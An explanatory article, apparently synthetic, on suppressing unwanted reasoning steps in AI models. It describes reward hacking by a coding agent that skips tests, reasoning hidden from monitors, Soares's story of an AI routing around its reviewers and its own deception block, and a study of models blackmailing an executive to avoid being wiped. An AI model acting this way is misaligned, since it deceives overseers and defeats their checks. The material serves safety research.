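# Removing or constraining specific reasoning steps in AI systems without loss of general capability

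## What it means to remove a reasoning step

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Its developers do not want some of those steps, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Removing a reasoning step means changing the model, or the way it runs, so that it stops one unwanted kind of reasoning, called the target step, but stays as capable at everything else. Suppression is any intervention that makes the target step, or the behaviour it leads to, less frequent.

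Safety is the usual motive for removing a reasoning step. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) lists models that subverted tests in coding tasks, deceived users or gave up when a problem was too hard. Extra steps also take computing power each time someone uses the model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that reasoning models can fail by producing irrelevant, unproductive or repetitive steps. Cutting only those steps would make the product cheaper and more reliable.

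### How a reasoning model works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates from all the text so far how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A reasoning model first writes out its reasoning, which most researchers call the chain of thought, and then writes its final answer. Some models work as agents, which can use tools such as a file editor and alternate between written reasoning and actions.

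To pick the next token, the model turns each token already in the text into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. The list at one layer and one position in the text is called an activation, and the whole process is called the model's internal computation. The weights are the numbers that control these calculations. Training changes them, but they normally stay fixed while the model runs.

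Two kinds of training come up often. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model examples, each with a question, a worked line of reasoning and an answer, and adjust the weights to make the model more likely to produce the same text. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a checker scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The checker can be an ordinary program; the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists exact answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers. When the score depends only on the final answer, this training reinforces any reasoning that yields a correct one, as *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) observes, and it rewards a trick that fools the checker as much as sound reasoning.

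Researchers who want to examine a model's activations as well as its text often use a probe. They run many texts through the model, record the activations, label each text by whether some concept is present, and fit a small classifier that predicts the label from the activation. The linear probe in *What are They Thinking?* (2026) is a very simple classifier that computes a weighted sum, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ, with one weight w for each number a in the activation, and classifies the concept as present if the sum is above some threshold.

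A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present in the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) urges caution about drawing conclusions from this alone, since the model may never use the information. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that written reasoning is itself part of the model's input, so a probe may detect only that the model has read its own words. Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention such as ablation, which deletes a component or direction from the activations so that researchers can see whether the behaviour changes.

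### A coding agent that skips its tests

Suppose a coding agent receives a half-finished program and an instruction to make all the unit tests pass. (A unit test is a short program that checks one piece of code.) Several tests fail because they rely on a component that doesn't exist yet. The agent writes in its reasoning that it could skip the failing tests by adding a small function to the test settings, and then does so. No tests fail any more, but the component is still missing.

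This case is closely based on one that OpenAI published in March 2025. It is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. If the checker in reinforcement learning counts only failed tests, skipping earns the same reward as a real fix, and training makes skipping more likely. Because the agent wrote down its plan, a monitor, meaning a second model or program that reads a model's reasoning or actions to flag misbehaviour, could detect it.

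A developer who wants to stop this could target the sentence about skipping the tests, the computation that produces it, the disposition to act on it, or the knowledge required to carry out the plan.

### The sentence and the computation behind it

The written sentence is the easiest target, because anyone can check whether it is gone, but it is also the least informative. An agent that no longer writes about skipping tests may still add a function that skips them. OpenAI reports that agents kept cheating after a penalty on their written reasoning taught them to leave out the plan. This is called obfuscation, where the written reasoning omits or disguises what the model is doing, and it leaves the developer with the same fault but no written warning of it.

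A plan can operate without appearing in the text, partly because a model needs written reasoning only for long chains of dependent steps. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves upward through the layers while the model works on a token. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer again only as a written token, which the model reads on its next pass. Written reasoning is therefore a kind of working memory. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to go through the text at some point, but adds that the incriminating part of the reasoning could still stay hidden. A short chain need not go through the text at all, so the argument gives no reason to expect a plan as short as "these tests fail, so skip them" to appear there.

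*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) goes further, arguing that frontier models, the most capable of their time, can already do consequential computation that leaves no interpretable trace in their output. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, find that frontier models still put their reasoning into text but can do more and more without it. Their main example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Press reports describe Astra as a "looped" transformer, a design that allows more reasoning between written tokens, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) does say that Astra has lower monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer can predict its behaviour less well from its written reasoning. Astra is also less likely to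 put incriminating information in that reasoning.

A claim to have removed the computation behind a reasoning step needs evidence from inside the model. Li and colleagues set a useful standard for linking text to computation, which requires that the activations encode the content of the step and that this encoding help cause the output. Showing that the step is gone is harder still, because the computation may be spread over many parts of the network, and failing to find a compact mechanism does not prove that none exists.

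### The disposition and the knowledge

The agent went wrong by skipping the tests. Noticing that it could skip them was not really a fault, since a careful human programmer would notice too. A better agent might write that it could skip the tests, add that this would leave the program broken, and go on to build the missing component. The sentence and the computation would both remain, and only the disposition to skip the tests would change. For many purposes this is the best available result, because a reader can still see the agent consider the option and reject it.

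At least one training method relies on this separation. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) divides the model's output into action tokens, such as a complete tool call, and thinking tokens. The method trains the model to imitate the action tokens, and it penalizes the thinking tokens only for drifting from what the original model would have written.

A disposition can also lead to more than one plan, so removing one computation may leave the disposition in place. For example, an agent that no longer thinks of using the skip function, but still tends to take whatever shortcut raises its score, could delete the contents of a failing test so that it passes trivially.

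The last target is the agent's knowledge of the testing software's skip function and where its settings are stored. Without this knowledge, the agent cannot carry out the plan, however strong its disposition to do so. But the disposition remains, and an agent that can open the software's manual during a task may recover the facts in seconds. Removing the knowledge would also prevent the agent from helping programmers who skip tests for good reasons, such as when a test applies only to another operating system.

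Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose specific knowledge or skills. Its literature makes a distinction like the one between a sentence and what lies behind it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates methods that aim to eliminate the influence of certain training data on the weights from methods that keep information out of the model's outputs, and warns that treating the two as interchangeable causes confusion about what unlearning can achieve. (This literature uses "suppression" only for the second group, which is narrower than the use above.) A survey of the field, *SoK* (2025), reports that true removal, the aim of the first group, often means modifying all of the model's weights, which may harm its usefulness, and that complete and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee.

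### Three measures of success

Whatever the target, a developer needs to know how much it was reduced, how long the reduction lasts, and how performance on unrelated tasks changes. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) judges suppression methods on all three together.

The first compares how often the model takes the target step before and after the intervention, in situations where it could have taken that step. The result depends heavily on what the developer counts. Counting sentences about skipped tests measures only what the model writes, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning will score obfuscation as a success. The developer can measure the behavior itself by counting skipped tests.

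Durability is how well suppression survives further training. It matters because most models keep changing as developers update them and customers fine-tune them for their own work. This later training can bring the behaviour back, whether it is unrelated to the target step or rewards the step again, as a new round of reinforcement learning with the same exploitable tests would.

The third measure is capability loss, the drop in performance on tasks unrelated to the target step. The other two measures alone are easy to satisfy. For example, an agent that refuses all programming work never skips a test, and that might remain true for a long time.

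To estimate how much an intervention reduces capability, developers usually compare average scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, before and after the intervention. An unchanged average is weak evidence that capability was preserved. The invented figures below are for a hypothetical developer who has trained the coding agent to stop skipping tests and then checks it on 1,000 programming tasks.

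| Tasks (invented figures) | Number of tasks | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General programming | 900 | 630 | 665 |
| Setting up and configuring tests | 100 | 70 | 35 |
| All tasks | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |

The average is 70% both times, but the agent has lost half of its ability to work with test settings, the skill closest to the target step. A gain of 35 tasks elsewhere, perhaps from the extra practice, exactly offsets the loss. *CapTrack* (2026) recommends reporting each group of skills separately because a single average systematically hides such differences.

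Group totals can also hide losses. The general programming row shows a net gain of 35, but that could mean 60 tasks went from right to wrong and 95 from wrong to right. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compare the same questions one by one. They measure forgetting, F, as the share of all questions that the model answers correctly before training and wrongly after it. Backward transfer, BT, is the share that go from wrong to right. The change in average accuracy is BT − F, so it can be zero even when both terms are large. They report the two separately because recalling one fact does not make up for forgetting another. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, record a case where the two nearly cancel, with 3.56% of answers lost and 3.61% gained.

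Counting question by question can overstate forgetting on multiple-choice tests, because a model may guess correctly before the change and incorrectly after it. A model that guessed at random on two-option questions both times would appear to forget a quarter of them. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the forgetting that guesswork alone would produce. With k options, and accuracy a before and b after, they estimate it as (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b). The first factor is the share of questions the model got right by luck, and the second is the chance of a wrong answer the next time. For the random guesser this comes to 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, which cancels the apparent forgetting. Programming tasks need the correction much less, since a model rarely writes a working program by luck.

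Even a corrected count measures only the model's answers, and the model may still encode a fact that it fails to produce under that test's wording. The test can therefore overstate how much capability was lost and, for much the same reason, how well a removal worked.

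## The argument that a blocked line of thought returns by another route

A coding agent that no longer thinks of skipping its tests may start emptying them instead, because taking a shortcut still helps it reach its goal. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, made a general argument about this kind of failure in *Deep Deceptiveness* (March 2023). He was answering researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think that simply training a system not to deceive had a decent chance of working, so his example of a reasoning step to block is deceiving the operators, the people who run the system and check its work. He presents deception as one case of a broader problem, and the same reasoning applies to any step that would help a system reach its goals.

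Soares sets aside two familiar difficulties. Developers may see only deceptive outputs, not the thinking that led to them, and penalizing visible deceptive thoughts may teach the system to hide them. He supposes instead that training has produced an internal mechanism that detects the beginnings of deceptive thinking and shuts them down. He argues that the system could still end up deceiving its operators.

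### The four premises

1. Deceiving the operators would help the system reach its goals. This is a fact about the world, so changing the system's thoughts does not change it.
2. General thinking skills find useful facts and exploit them.
3. Skills that are harmless one at a time can combine to reach the conclusion that the block was meant to prevent.
4. A block broad enough to stop every such combination would damage general intelligence, because intelligence consists largely of combining skills in new ways.

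Soares concludes that penalizing deceptive thoughts may seem to work in a weak system but fail in a strong one, unless the developers understand the system's thinking far better than he expects them to.

In the coding agent's case, the fact in premise 1 is that its checker has a flaw. Deleting every thought about skipping does not fix the flaw, so an agent that rediscovers it can exploit it again.

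Soares defends premise 2 with an analogy in *Truth and Advantage*, which he posted the same month. Suppose developers want to stop a system from learning that the Earth is round. They can do this with a weak system by feeding it flat-Earth writings. A more capable system picks up trigonometry, an understanding of shadows and a map of Egypt, and can then repeat Eratosthenes' calculation. The Sun is directly overhead at Syene at noon on midsummer's day, but about 7.2 degrees from overhead at Alexandria. If the Sun's rays arrive parallel, the ground between the two cities must curve by 7.2 degrees, a fiftieth of a circle, so the Earth's circumference is about fifty times the distance between them. The developers can't train against trigonometry without ruining the system for other work.

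Training changes a network's weights in small steps, but Soares argues that developers still may not catch a forbidden belief early. He says its precursors are half-learned trigonometry and a rough map, which look nothing like the belief. Once the system has all the pieces, it can combine them in a single step.

Premise 3 is only that harmless skills *can* combine in this way. To argue that they will, Soares relies on the number of combinations a capable system tries, each with some chance of exposing the advantage in a form the block misses. If that chance is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With invented values of 1 in 10,000 for p and 50,000 for n, the result is more than 99%. But nobody has measured p, and it might fall as ability grows if the system used its abilities to avoid deception. In several replies to Soares,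 the argument is in effect that it would.

### The wet-lab story

Soares illustrates the premises with a story he calls fanciful and unlikely. An AI system is designing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, and it sends instructions for experiments to a biology lab run by people. One batch of instructions is longer than any before it. During a routine search for possible problems, the system finds in the records that the lab takes longer to start work when the instructions are longer, and that the delay grows faster than the length. It extrapolates and estimates a more than 1% chance that this batch will tie up the lab for 200 years.

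The delays actually happen because operators inspect long instructions and often discard them. The system has no memory of the discarded batches because its developers, following older research on safely interruptible systems, kept such interruptions out of its training. It also cannot reason about operator review, because the block treats that as a first step towards deception. Getting past the reviewers would still help the system finish its work, as premise 1 states.

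As expected from premise 2, the system applies ordinary problem-solving to the delays. It finds that they depend on the length and novelty of the instructions and correlate with the style of the operators' questions that day. The block then stalls this line of thought. A separate process that monitors for stalled work restarts it, and it stalls again. Nothing so far is deceptive, and developers would want a system to investigate delays and restart stalled work.

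Premise 3 applies when the supervising process tries a method that has worked elsewhere, translating a problem into an abstract form and solving it there. It represents the situation as a graph, a set of points joined by weighted links. Some points represent operators, and the weights represent how likely they are to check the instructions carefully. A brute-force search of the graph finds a solution, which is to send a dozen or so much smaller requests first and then send the long one on a particular weekday. When carried out in the lab, this plan gets the instructions past the reviewers. The block does not react because it was not trained to recognize deception in a graph.

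The developers could try to extend the block to graphs. But the system uses the same methods to play strategy games and route traffic through networks, and a block that interfered with those methods might damage these abilities too, as described in premise 4.

Soares then extends the scenario. The system translates its solution back into the language of lab instructions and finds that every step makes sense there. It concludes that something other than missing knowledge stopped its original line of thought, so it investigates and comes to treat the block as a fault to repair. Soares also mentions a more extreme route, in which a system writes a new AI without copying the block and hands it the task. A detector of deceptive thoughts might not flag this, because leaving something out of a program is not in itself deceptive.

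Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, commenting on a draft, asked why the system would need anything as elaborate as a graph when a more mundane way around the block should be easier to find. Soares accepted this as a fair question. If anything, a mundane route would strengthen his argument, since weaker systems could find it too. The story provides no evidence about how often either kind of route would occur in a real network, and Soares says he expects real AI thinking to look much stranger.

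### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the same institute, had already described a simpler form of the problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained technical ideas. A system might give every available plan a score, U, and pick the plan with the highest score. If the developers dislike its top plan, X, they might add a negative term, P, to the scores of plans like X. The system then picks the plan with the highest U + P, which is often very similar to X but not covered by P, because whatever made X score well tends to make similar plans score well too.

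Invented scores for the coding agent show how this works. The penalty here is 100 points for using the skip function.

| Plan (invented figures) | Score before the penalty | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Use the skip function | 95 | −5 |
| Empty the failing tests | 94 | 94 |
| Build the missing component | 70 | 70 |

After the first penalty, the agent empties the tests. If the developers also penalized emptying tests, honest work would become the agent's best plan, and they might conclude that they had fixed the fault. But a more capable agent would have more plans to choose from, which might include writing a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer without doing the work.

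Yudkowsky gives the example of a system whose goal is to make people happy. It plans to give them heroin, and after a penalty on heroin it turns to cocaine. Further penalties lead it to research drugs that are not on the list of penalized ones, to pay people to administer heroin, and to plan an advertising campaign for heroin. Between penalties it goes back to helping landladies with the garbage, and all seems well until its abilities grow again.

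Arbital lists three conditions under which the problem should recur. The system must be searching for anything that meets its criterion, so that it moves to another option when one is blocked. The space of options must also be too rich for the developers to check in full. No one can list every chemical that works like heroin, for example, whereas developers could forbid the centre square in noughts and crosses and be sure that no other square plays the same role. Finally, the developers must be unable to state exactly what they value. Chess programs avoid the problem because the rules of chess define a win precisely.

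Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed in a comment that "maximize this, except for these bad cases" is a hopeless design, but doubted that sensible developers would build it. On this view, the argument rules out one kind of system and has little bearing on others. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had an advanced system to test, but Yudkowsky suspected that such systems would end up searching a rich space of options for the best one whatever their original design, even if they began as one of the alternatives Christiano had proposed.

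*Deep Deceptiveness* goes further than Yudkowsky's older article, in which penalties fail because the developers draw the boundary in the wrong place. In the wet-lab story, the boundary may be right for every plan the system considers in familiar terms, but the block still fails because the plan appears in a form the block cannot detect.

### Two ways out

Soares does not think the problem is impossible. One solution is to make premise 1 false by building a system whose goals deception would not serve. Such a system could freely consider whether to deceive its operators, and the correct answer would be no. This is easy in narrow cases. For example, if a checker reliably detects skipped tests, the system gains nothing by skipping them. For a system that works in the open world, *Truth and Advantage* treats making premise 1 false as equivalent to solving the whole problem of giving an AI the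 right goals.

The other solution is to ensure that the system never combines its skills in the dangerous way. Developers would need to understand its thinking well enough to notice when safe patterns start to add up to deception. Soares suggests a list of subjects the system may think about, an alarm whenever a new combination of ideas sharply raises its expected chance of success, and a large staff to review the alarms. He believes that people who expect honesty training to work easily are relying on this solution without having the understanding it requires.

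He also considers a system that knows deception would benefit it but never acts on that knowledge. He thinks this is worth attempting, but expects a capable system to find plans that exploit the advantage in forms its training did not cover, much as it finds forbidden facts by new routes. He admits that he has not fully explained this parallel between noticing facts and exploiting them, and that he asserts it without much defence. A person can know that theft would benefit them and still not steal, so much of his argument here depends on the parallel.

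### Avoiding deception on purpose

Soares's imaginary system is blocked from having certain thoughts, but it does not have honesty as a goal. Critics have concentrated on this difference. In their slides about the essay, also titled *Deep Deceptiveness*, Johnson and Anand pick out comments by the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Byrnes, who both imagine a system that avoids deception on purpose.

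Kokotajlo would have the system mark down any plan that involves deception, instead of blocking thoughts about it. The system could still think about deception and might know that it would help with the task. It would also mark down attempts to get around this rule, such as searching for plans that have the effects of deception without technically counting as deception. Deception is a relation between the system and a person, so the system can treat a misled operator as a bad outcome and plan to avoid it, as it would a broken machine.

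Suppose the owners of a firm refuse to break certain rules, and an employee suggests turning the firm's problem into a graph, searching for the best path and hiring contractors to carry out the result. The owners would probably see this as a way around their rules, and would insist on checking what the contractors would have to do. A system that behaved like these owners would translate the wet-lab solution back into ordinary terms and reject it.

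Defenders of Soares answer that this judgement has to work on every form a plan can take, including forms the system has not invented yet. In their view, a fixed test would eventually fail, so the judgement would have to draw on all of the system's abilities and improve as they improve. A system like that would already care about honesty, which nobody knows how to guarantee. They also argue that general searches for solutions tend to turn up deceptive ones, so rejecting every such search would leave the system unable to do much, while a looser judgement would let some deceptive plans through.

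If the system treats deception as a bad outcome, premise 1 is false for it, because deceiving the operators no longer serves its overall goals. The reply proposes how to reach Soares's first way out. The two sides disagree about how hard that is, and both are guessing about what training produces. Kokotajlo hopes that an aversion to deception is a simple enough goal for careful, early training to instil, while Soares's defenders expect it to be about as hard to instil as any other value.

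### Whether the constraint survives reflection

Byrnes objects that the story's setup makes dishonesty inevitable, because the system applies all its intelligence to the biology problem and none to being honest. If it also had a strong desire to be honest, and endorsed that desire when it reflected on its own goals, it would look for ways its plans might mislead someone and count finding and fixing them as a success. It would also want to keep the desire, since losing it would make future deception more likely.

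Two competing goals can coexist in a system without one eventually defeating the other, as a simple example shows. Let a be the effort that a system puts into biology and b the effort it puts into honesty, with a fixed total T = a + b. If the system maximizes log a + log b, it divides its effort equally, because the best choice satisfies 1/a = 1/b. It never drops honesty, because log b falls without limit as b approaches zero. If it maximized 2a + b instead, it would put everything into biology. Stability therefore depends on how the system weighs its goals against each other, which developers do not set directly. The example also assumes that b stands for real honesty, but a system might have learned to value only the absence of complaints.

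The main counter-reply is that a penalty for deception is in practice a penalty for detected deception, which can teach the system a different lesson. Critics of Byrnes also expect penalties to produce reflexes to avoid certain thoughts, and they doubt that these reflexes will become goals. "Invent this material" gives the system something to pursue, whereas "do not deceive" rules out a large and vague set of actions. A system that reflected on its reflexes might treat them as obstacles to its real goals, as the system in the story starts to do.

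Byrnes rejects only the claim that training by penalties will inevitably fail. He accepts that it could easily go wrong and has called it a poor plan. He grants that if deception becomes unpleasant to think about, checking a plan for deception may become unpleasant too, and the system may stop checking. Rewarding honest conduct might work better. Timing is another difficulty, because a system may need considerable ability and self-understanding before it can hold a stable goal of honesty, and by then it may already be able to get around its constraints.

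### Learning without a definition

Some of the pessimism about training comes from the fact that no one can define deception exactly. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to sort just 20 situations into "deceptive" and "not deceptive", and each is a possible category. Training data covers only a tiny fraction of the situations a system could meet, so a great many categories fit the data equally well but differ on situations outside it.

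One reader of the essay objected that poetry has no exact definition either, and the same count of categories would make it impossible to learn, yet language models write it. Training evidently favours some categories over others, perhaps the ones that people use. If so, "deceptive" might be among them.

The reply is that mistaking prose for a poem is harmless, whereas a model that mistakes a deceptive plan for an honest one may carry it out. A system that searches for high-scoring plans will also tend to find such mistakes, because a deceptive plan that passes as honest keeps the advantage it gains from deception. Models also learned poetry as a by-product of predicting enormous amounts of text, and no equally broad task is known to produce honesty.

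The poetry example shows that a model can learn a concept that has not been defined. It does not show whether a model's concept of deception stays accurate when the model is searching hard for a plan. The optimists assume that it does and the pessimists that it does not, and both could be right about different models.

### The exchange with Holden Karnofsky

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, pressed Soares on a related question and described their exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), which Soares reviewed. They imagined a model about 1,000 times the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, trained first to predict text and then, over about ten episodes of reinforcement learning, to imitate a particular alignment researcher. Both agreed that a fully faithful imitation should be safe, because the researcher would not do anything obviously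 dangerous. They disagreed about an imperfect imitation that was good enough to produce important new research.

Soares thinks that shallow imitation fails when a model does new research, because the work goes beyond its examples. The model would need general habits such as removing obstacles, keeping its options open and rethinking its aims. Human writing is full of examples of these habits but has far fewer showing exactly what a decent person would refuse to do in an extraordinary situation. Mistakes in the general habits also tend to get corrected because the model can detect the resulting failures, while nothing similar corrects mistakes about what to refuse. Soares therefore expects such a model to be able to get around its constraints before they are reliable.

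Karnofsky considers this possible but much less likely. He thinks a realistic amount of training might be enough to make a model reliably avoid obviously dangerous acts, a far lower standard than sharing all human values. He also thinks a model could do excellent research while being narrow, unreflective and in many ways dumb. If he is right, premise 4 is weaker than it looks, because developers could remove some general habits and still have a useful researcher.

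Soares was about 85% confident in his view. He attributed this to a mental game in which he proposes a way for the model to go wrong, imagines what training data would have prevented it, and then looks for another way it could go wrong. Karnofsky relied on his own picture of creative work and on conversations with machine-learning researchers who, as he understood them, rejected Soares's intuition. He allowed that someone who had thought it through in more detail might be about 70% confident.

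A commenter on the Karnofsky–Soares discussion described how a good research habit might undermine a constraint. Researchers who get stuck often ask why they wanted a result and how else they could get what they need. A system that applied this habit to its own top-level goals would tend to find loopholes in them. The commenter still gave the argument much less weight than Soares does.

### Predictions that experiments could check

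Soares's argument allows for early evidence of the problem. In *Truth and Advantage* he expects laboratory examples of a system that learns a technique in one domain and uses it to discover facts in another, and he thought the ChatGPT of 2023 could probably provide one. Such a demonstration would support premise 2 and part of premise 3. The harder questions are whether suppressed behaviour returns as models improve, and what must be given up to prevent this.

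If Soares is right, the same suppression method should work on weak models and fail on stronger ones. Researchers could test this by applying the method to a series of increasingly capable models and measuring how often each takes the target step in tasks where it still helps. A rate that stayed low or fell as ability grew would favour Kokotajlo and Byrnes. However, *Deep Deceptiveness* treats success with young systems as weak evidence, arguing that people who would refuse to stab a hundred civilians may still be willing to drop a bomb that kills tens of thousands. Someone who agrees with Soares could then dismiss any good result by saying that the models were too weak, so the test is fair only if both sides state in advance how capable the models must be for the result to count.

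The behaviour should also come back by routes that the training did not cover. For the coding agent, researchers could penalize the skip function and then count every task in which the tests pass but the component is missing, by any method. They would also need a comparison group of agents with a checker that catches all such methods. Premise 1 gains support if the new shortcuts appear only where they give an advantage. If they appear equally often in both groups, something other than the advantage is producing them. A more specific test, based on the wet-lab story, is to train a model not to plan around reviewers and then give it the same problem as an abstract puzzle about a graph. Solving the puzzle would not be enough to confirm the story, since the model would also have to translate between the problem and the puzzle without help and act on the result.

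If premise 4 is correct, the agent will lose more capability as the block gets broader. To test this, researchers could train one version of the agent to avoid the skip function, another to avoid all changes to test files, and a third to avoid recasting any problem in a new form. For each version, they would record how many shortcuts remain and how much worse it does on unrelated tasks, especially unfamiliar ones that need a new approach. Soares's argument implies that the loss becomes severe before the last shortcuts disappear. A block that removed nearly all of them with little loss, in a model that could still do original research, would be strong evidence against him.

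## Finding which reasoning steps affect the answer

Removing a reasoning step is worthwhile only if the step affects what the model does. Written reasoning can run to well over a hundred sentences, and many of them don't affect the answer. Researchers have developed several ways to find the sentences that do.

The simplest test is to stop the model partway and make it answer at once. If its answers change after it has written a certain sentence, that sentence appears to matter. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) points out that this test can miss the importance of early sentences. Suppose the model makes a plan near the beginning that leads it to a calculation near the end, and the answer depends on that calculation. If the model has to answer right after making the plan, it gets the problem wrong, so the test attributes the correct answer to the calculation alone.

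### Resampling from a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning instead. A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can continue the same text in many different ways. Their method uses this to test one sentence at a time:

1. Cut a finished piece of reasoning just before the sentence.
2. Have the model continue from the cut 100 times, and record the final answers.
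3. Have it continue 100 times from just after the sentence, so that every continuation includes it.
4. In the first group, keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning.
5. Compare the final answers of the two groups.

For step 4, a separate program turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two sentences count as different if the similarity of their lists is below 0.8, the median in the data.

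The importance of the sentence is then

importance = Σ p′(a) × ln[p′(a) / p(a)],

where p(a) is the share of continuations with the sentence that end in answer a, p′(a) is the share without it, and the sum covers all the answers. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two groups give the same spread of answers and grows as they move apart.

One of the test problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. A base-16 digit takes up to four binary digits, so the model's reasoning first leads towards 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. Sentence 13 is a plan to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which leads to 19. The chance of a correct answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and then rises sharply at sentence 13. Forcing an immediate answer does not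 reveal this rise, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

The figures below are invented, but they show how the score for such a sentence works.

| Continuations (invented figures) | Number | Answer 19 | Answer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sentence 13 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| New sentence with a different meaning | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| New sentence with the same meaning | 60 | 54 | 6 |

The model answers correctly 90% of the time with the original sentence, but only 40% of the time when a sentence with a different meaning replaces it. The importance of the original sentence is therefore 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. Without step 4, which filters out replacements that mean the same thing as the original, the researchers would count all 100 replacements. Of these, 70% lead to the correct answer, 19, so the score would drop to 0.15. The filter makes the estimate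 unreliable when only a few replacements differ in meaning.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to ten competition mathematics problems that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They analyzed one correct and one incorrect solution to each. Sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked had the highest importance. Calculations made up a third of all sentences but scored lower, as did recalled facts. A smaller model showed the same pattern. Calculations probably score lower because they often follow almost automatically from the plan before them. For example, in a problem about counting the digits in page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance that the model would later write "Starting with the 4's" by 39 percentage points.

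If the coding agent works the same way, the sentence where it decides to skip the tests should affect the result more than the sentences where it works out how to do so. This is an extrapolation from ten mathematics problems and two fairly small models.

### When the model writes the idea again

The filter in step 4 checks only the sentence right after the cut. The model may write something different there but return to the original idea a few sentences later. The answer then stays the same, so the idea looks unimportant even if the model could not have reached that answer without it.

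Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure how hard it is to remove an idea from a model's reasoning. They resample from the sentence that expresses the idea and search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning. If the match is close enough, they cut the text there and resample again, repeating this until no close match appears. The idea's resilience is the number of rounds in which it reappears. They then recalculate the original sentence's importance using only continuations in which nothing similar appears at the cut or anywhere after it.

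Suppose, using invented figures, that the coding agent skips its tests in 80 of 100 continuations that contain the sentence "I could skip the failing tests". Researchers then generate 100 continuations with the sentence replaced by something different, and the agent still skips the tests in 75 of them. The sentence therefore has an importance of less than 0.01. But in 75 of the 100 continuations with a replacement, the agent thinks of skipping again later, and it skips the tests in 72 of those. In the 25 where the idea never returns, it skips them only 3 times. If researchers compare the original continuations with those 25 alone, the importance is about 1.08. This score may also be misleading, because the 25 are not a random sample. The agent may not have thought of skipping again because it had already found a proper fix, which would explain part of the difference.

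Macar and colleagues tried the method on a scenario from the AI company Anthropic. A model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. They collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four models. Sentences about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had larger effects. The older score, which doesn't account for ideas that return, was about equal for all kinds of sentence.

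A developer reading this reasoning would probably want to remove the sentences about survival first, but the model would probably still blackmail people without them. Macar and colleagues do not rule out a role for self-preservation, since their method examines only the text.

The way researchers edit the text also affects the result. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the blackmail reasoning. Sentences they wrote themselves or copied from other reasoning had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. When they instead resampled until the model produced a sentence with a similar meaning, the rate fell much further, sometimes to zero. A handwritten edit that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the step is unimportant.

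Other experiments damage a step and measure how often the model still answers correctly. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) used 600 mathematics problems that all nine models had solved. They cut each solution at five points and damaged it in seven ways, for instance by adding a wrong step, a false fact or random characters. Each model then continued eight times. In most cases, nearly all the problems still had a correct answer in at least five of the eight continuations. Small models did worse, and early damage was more harmful. Phrases of doubt such as "wait", which some suppression methods block, helped the models recover. But recovery could more than triple the length of the reasoning, and the experiment included only problems the models had already solved.

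*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports less favourable results, with a wrong first step typically lowering accuracy by 3.7% to 11.4%. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that models often failed to recover from an irrelevant thought. In 28 of 30 failures the researchers examined, the model continued with the irrelevant subject.

Models sometimes recover from an error without correcting it in their written reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models derived from DeepSeek's R1 gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of grade-school problems while an inserted error remained uncorrected in their reasoning. On harder problems the range was 41% to 59%. The models openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of the grade-school cases. An uncorrected error in the reasoning therefore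 does not reliably mean that the answer is wrong.

### Correct answers from invalid steps

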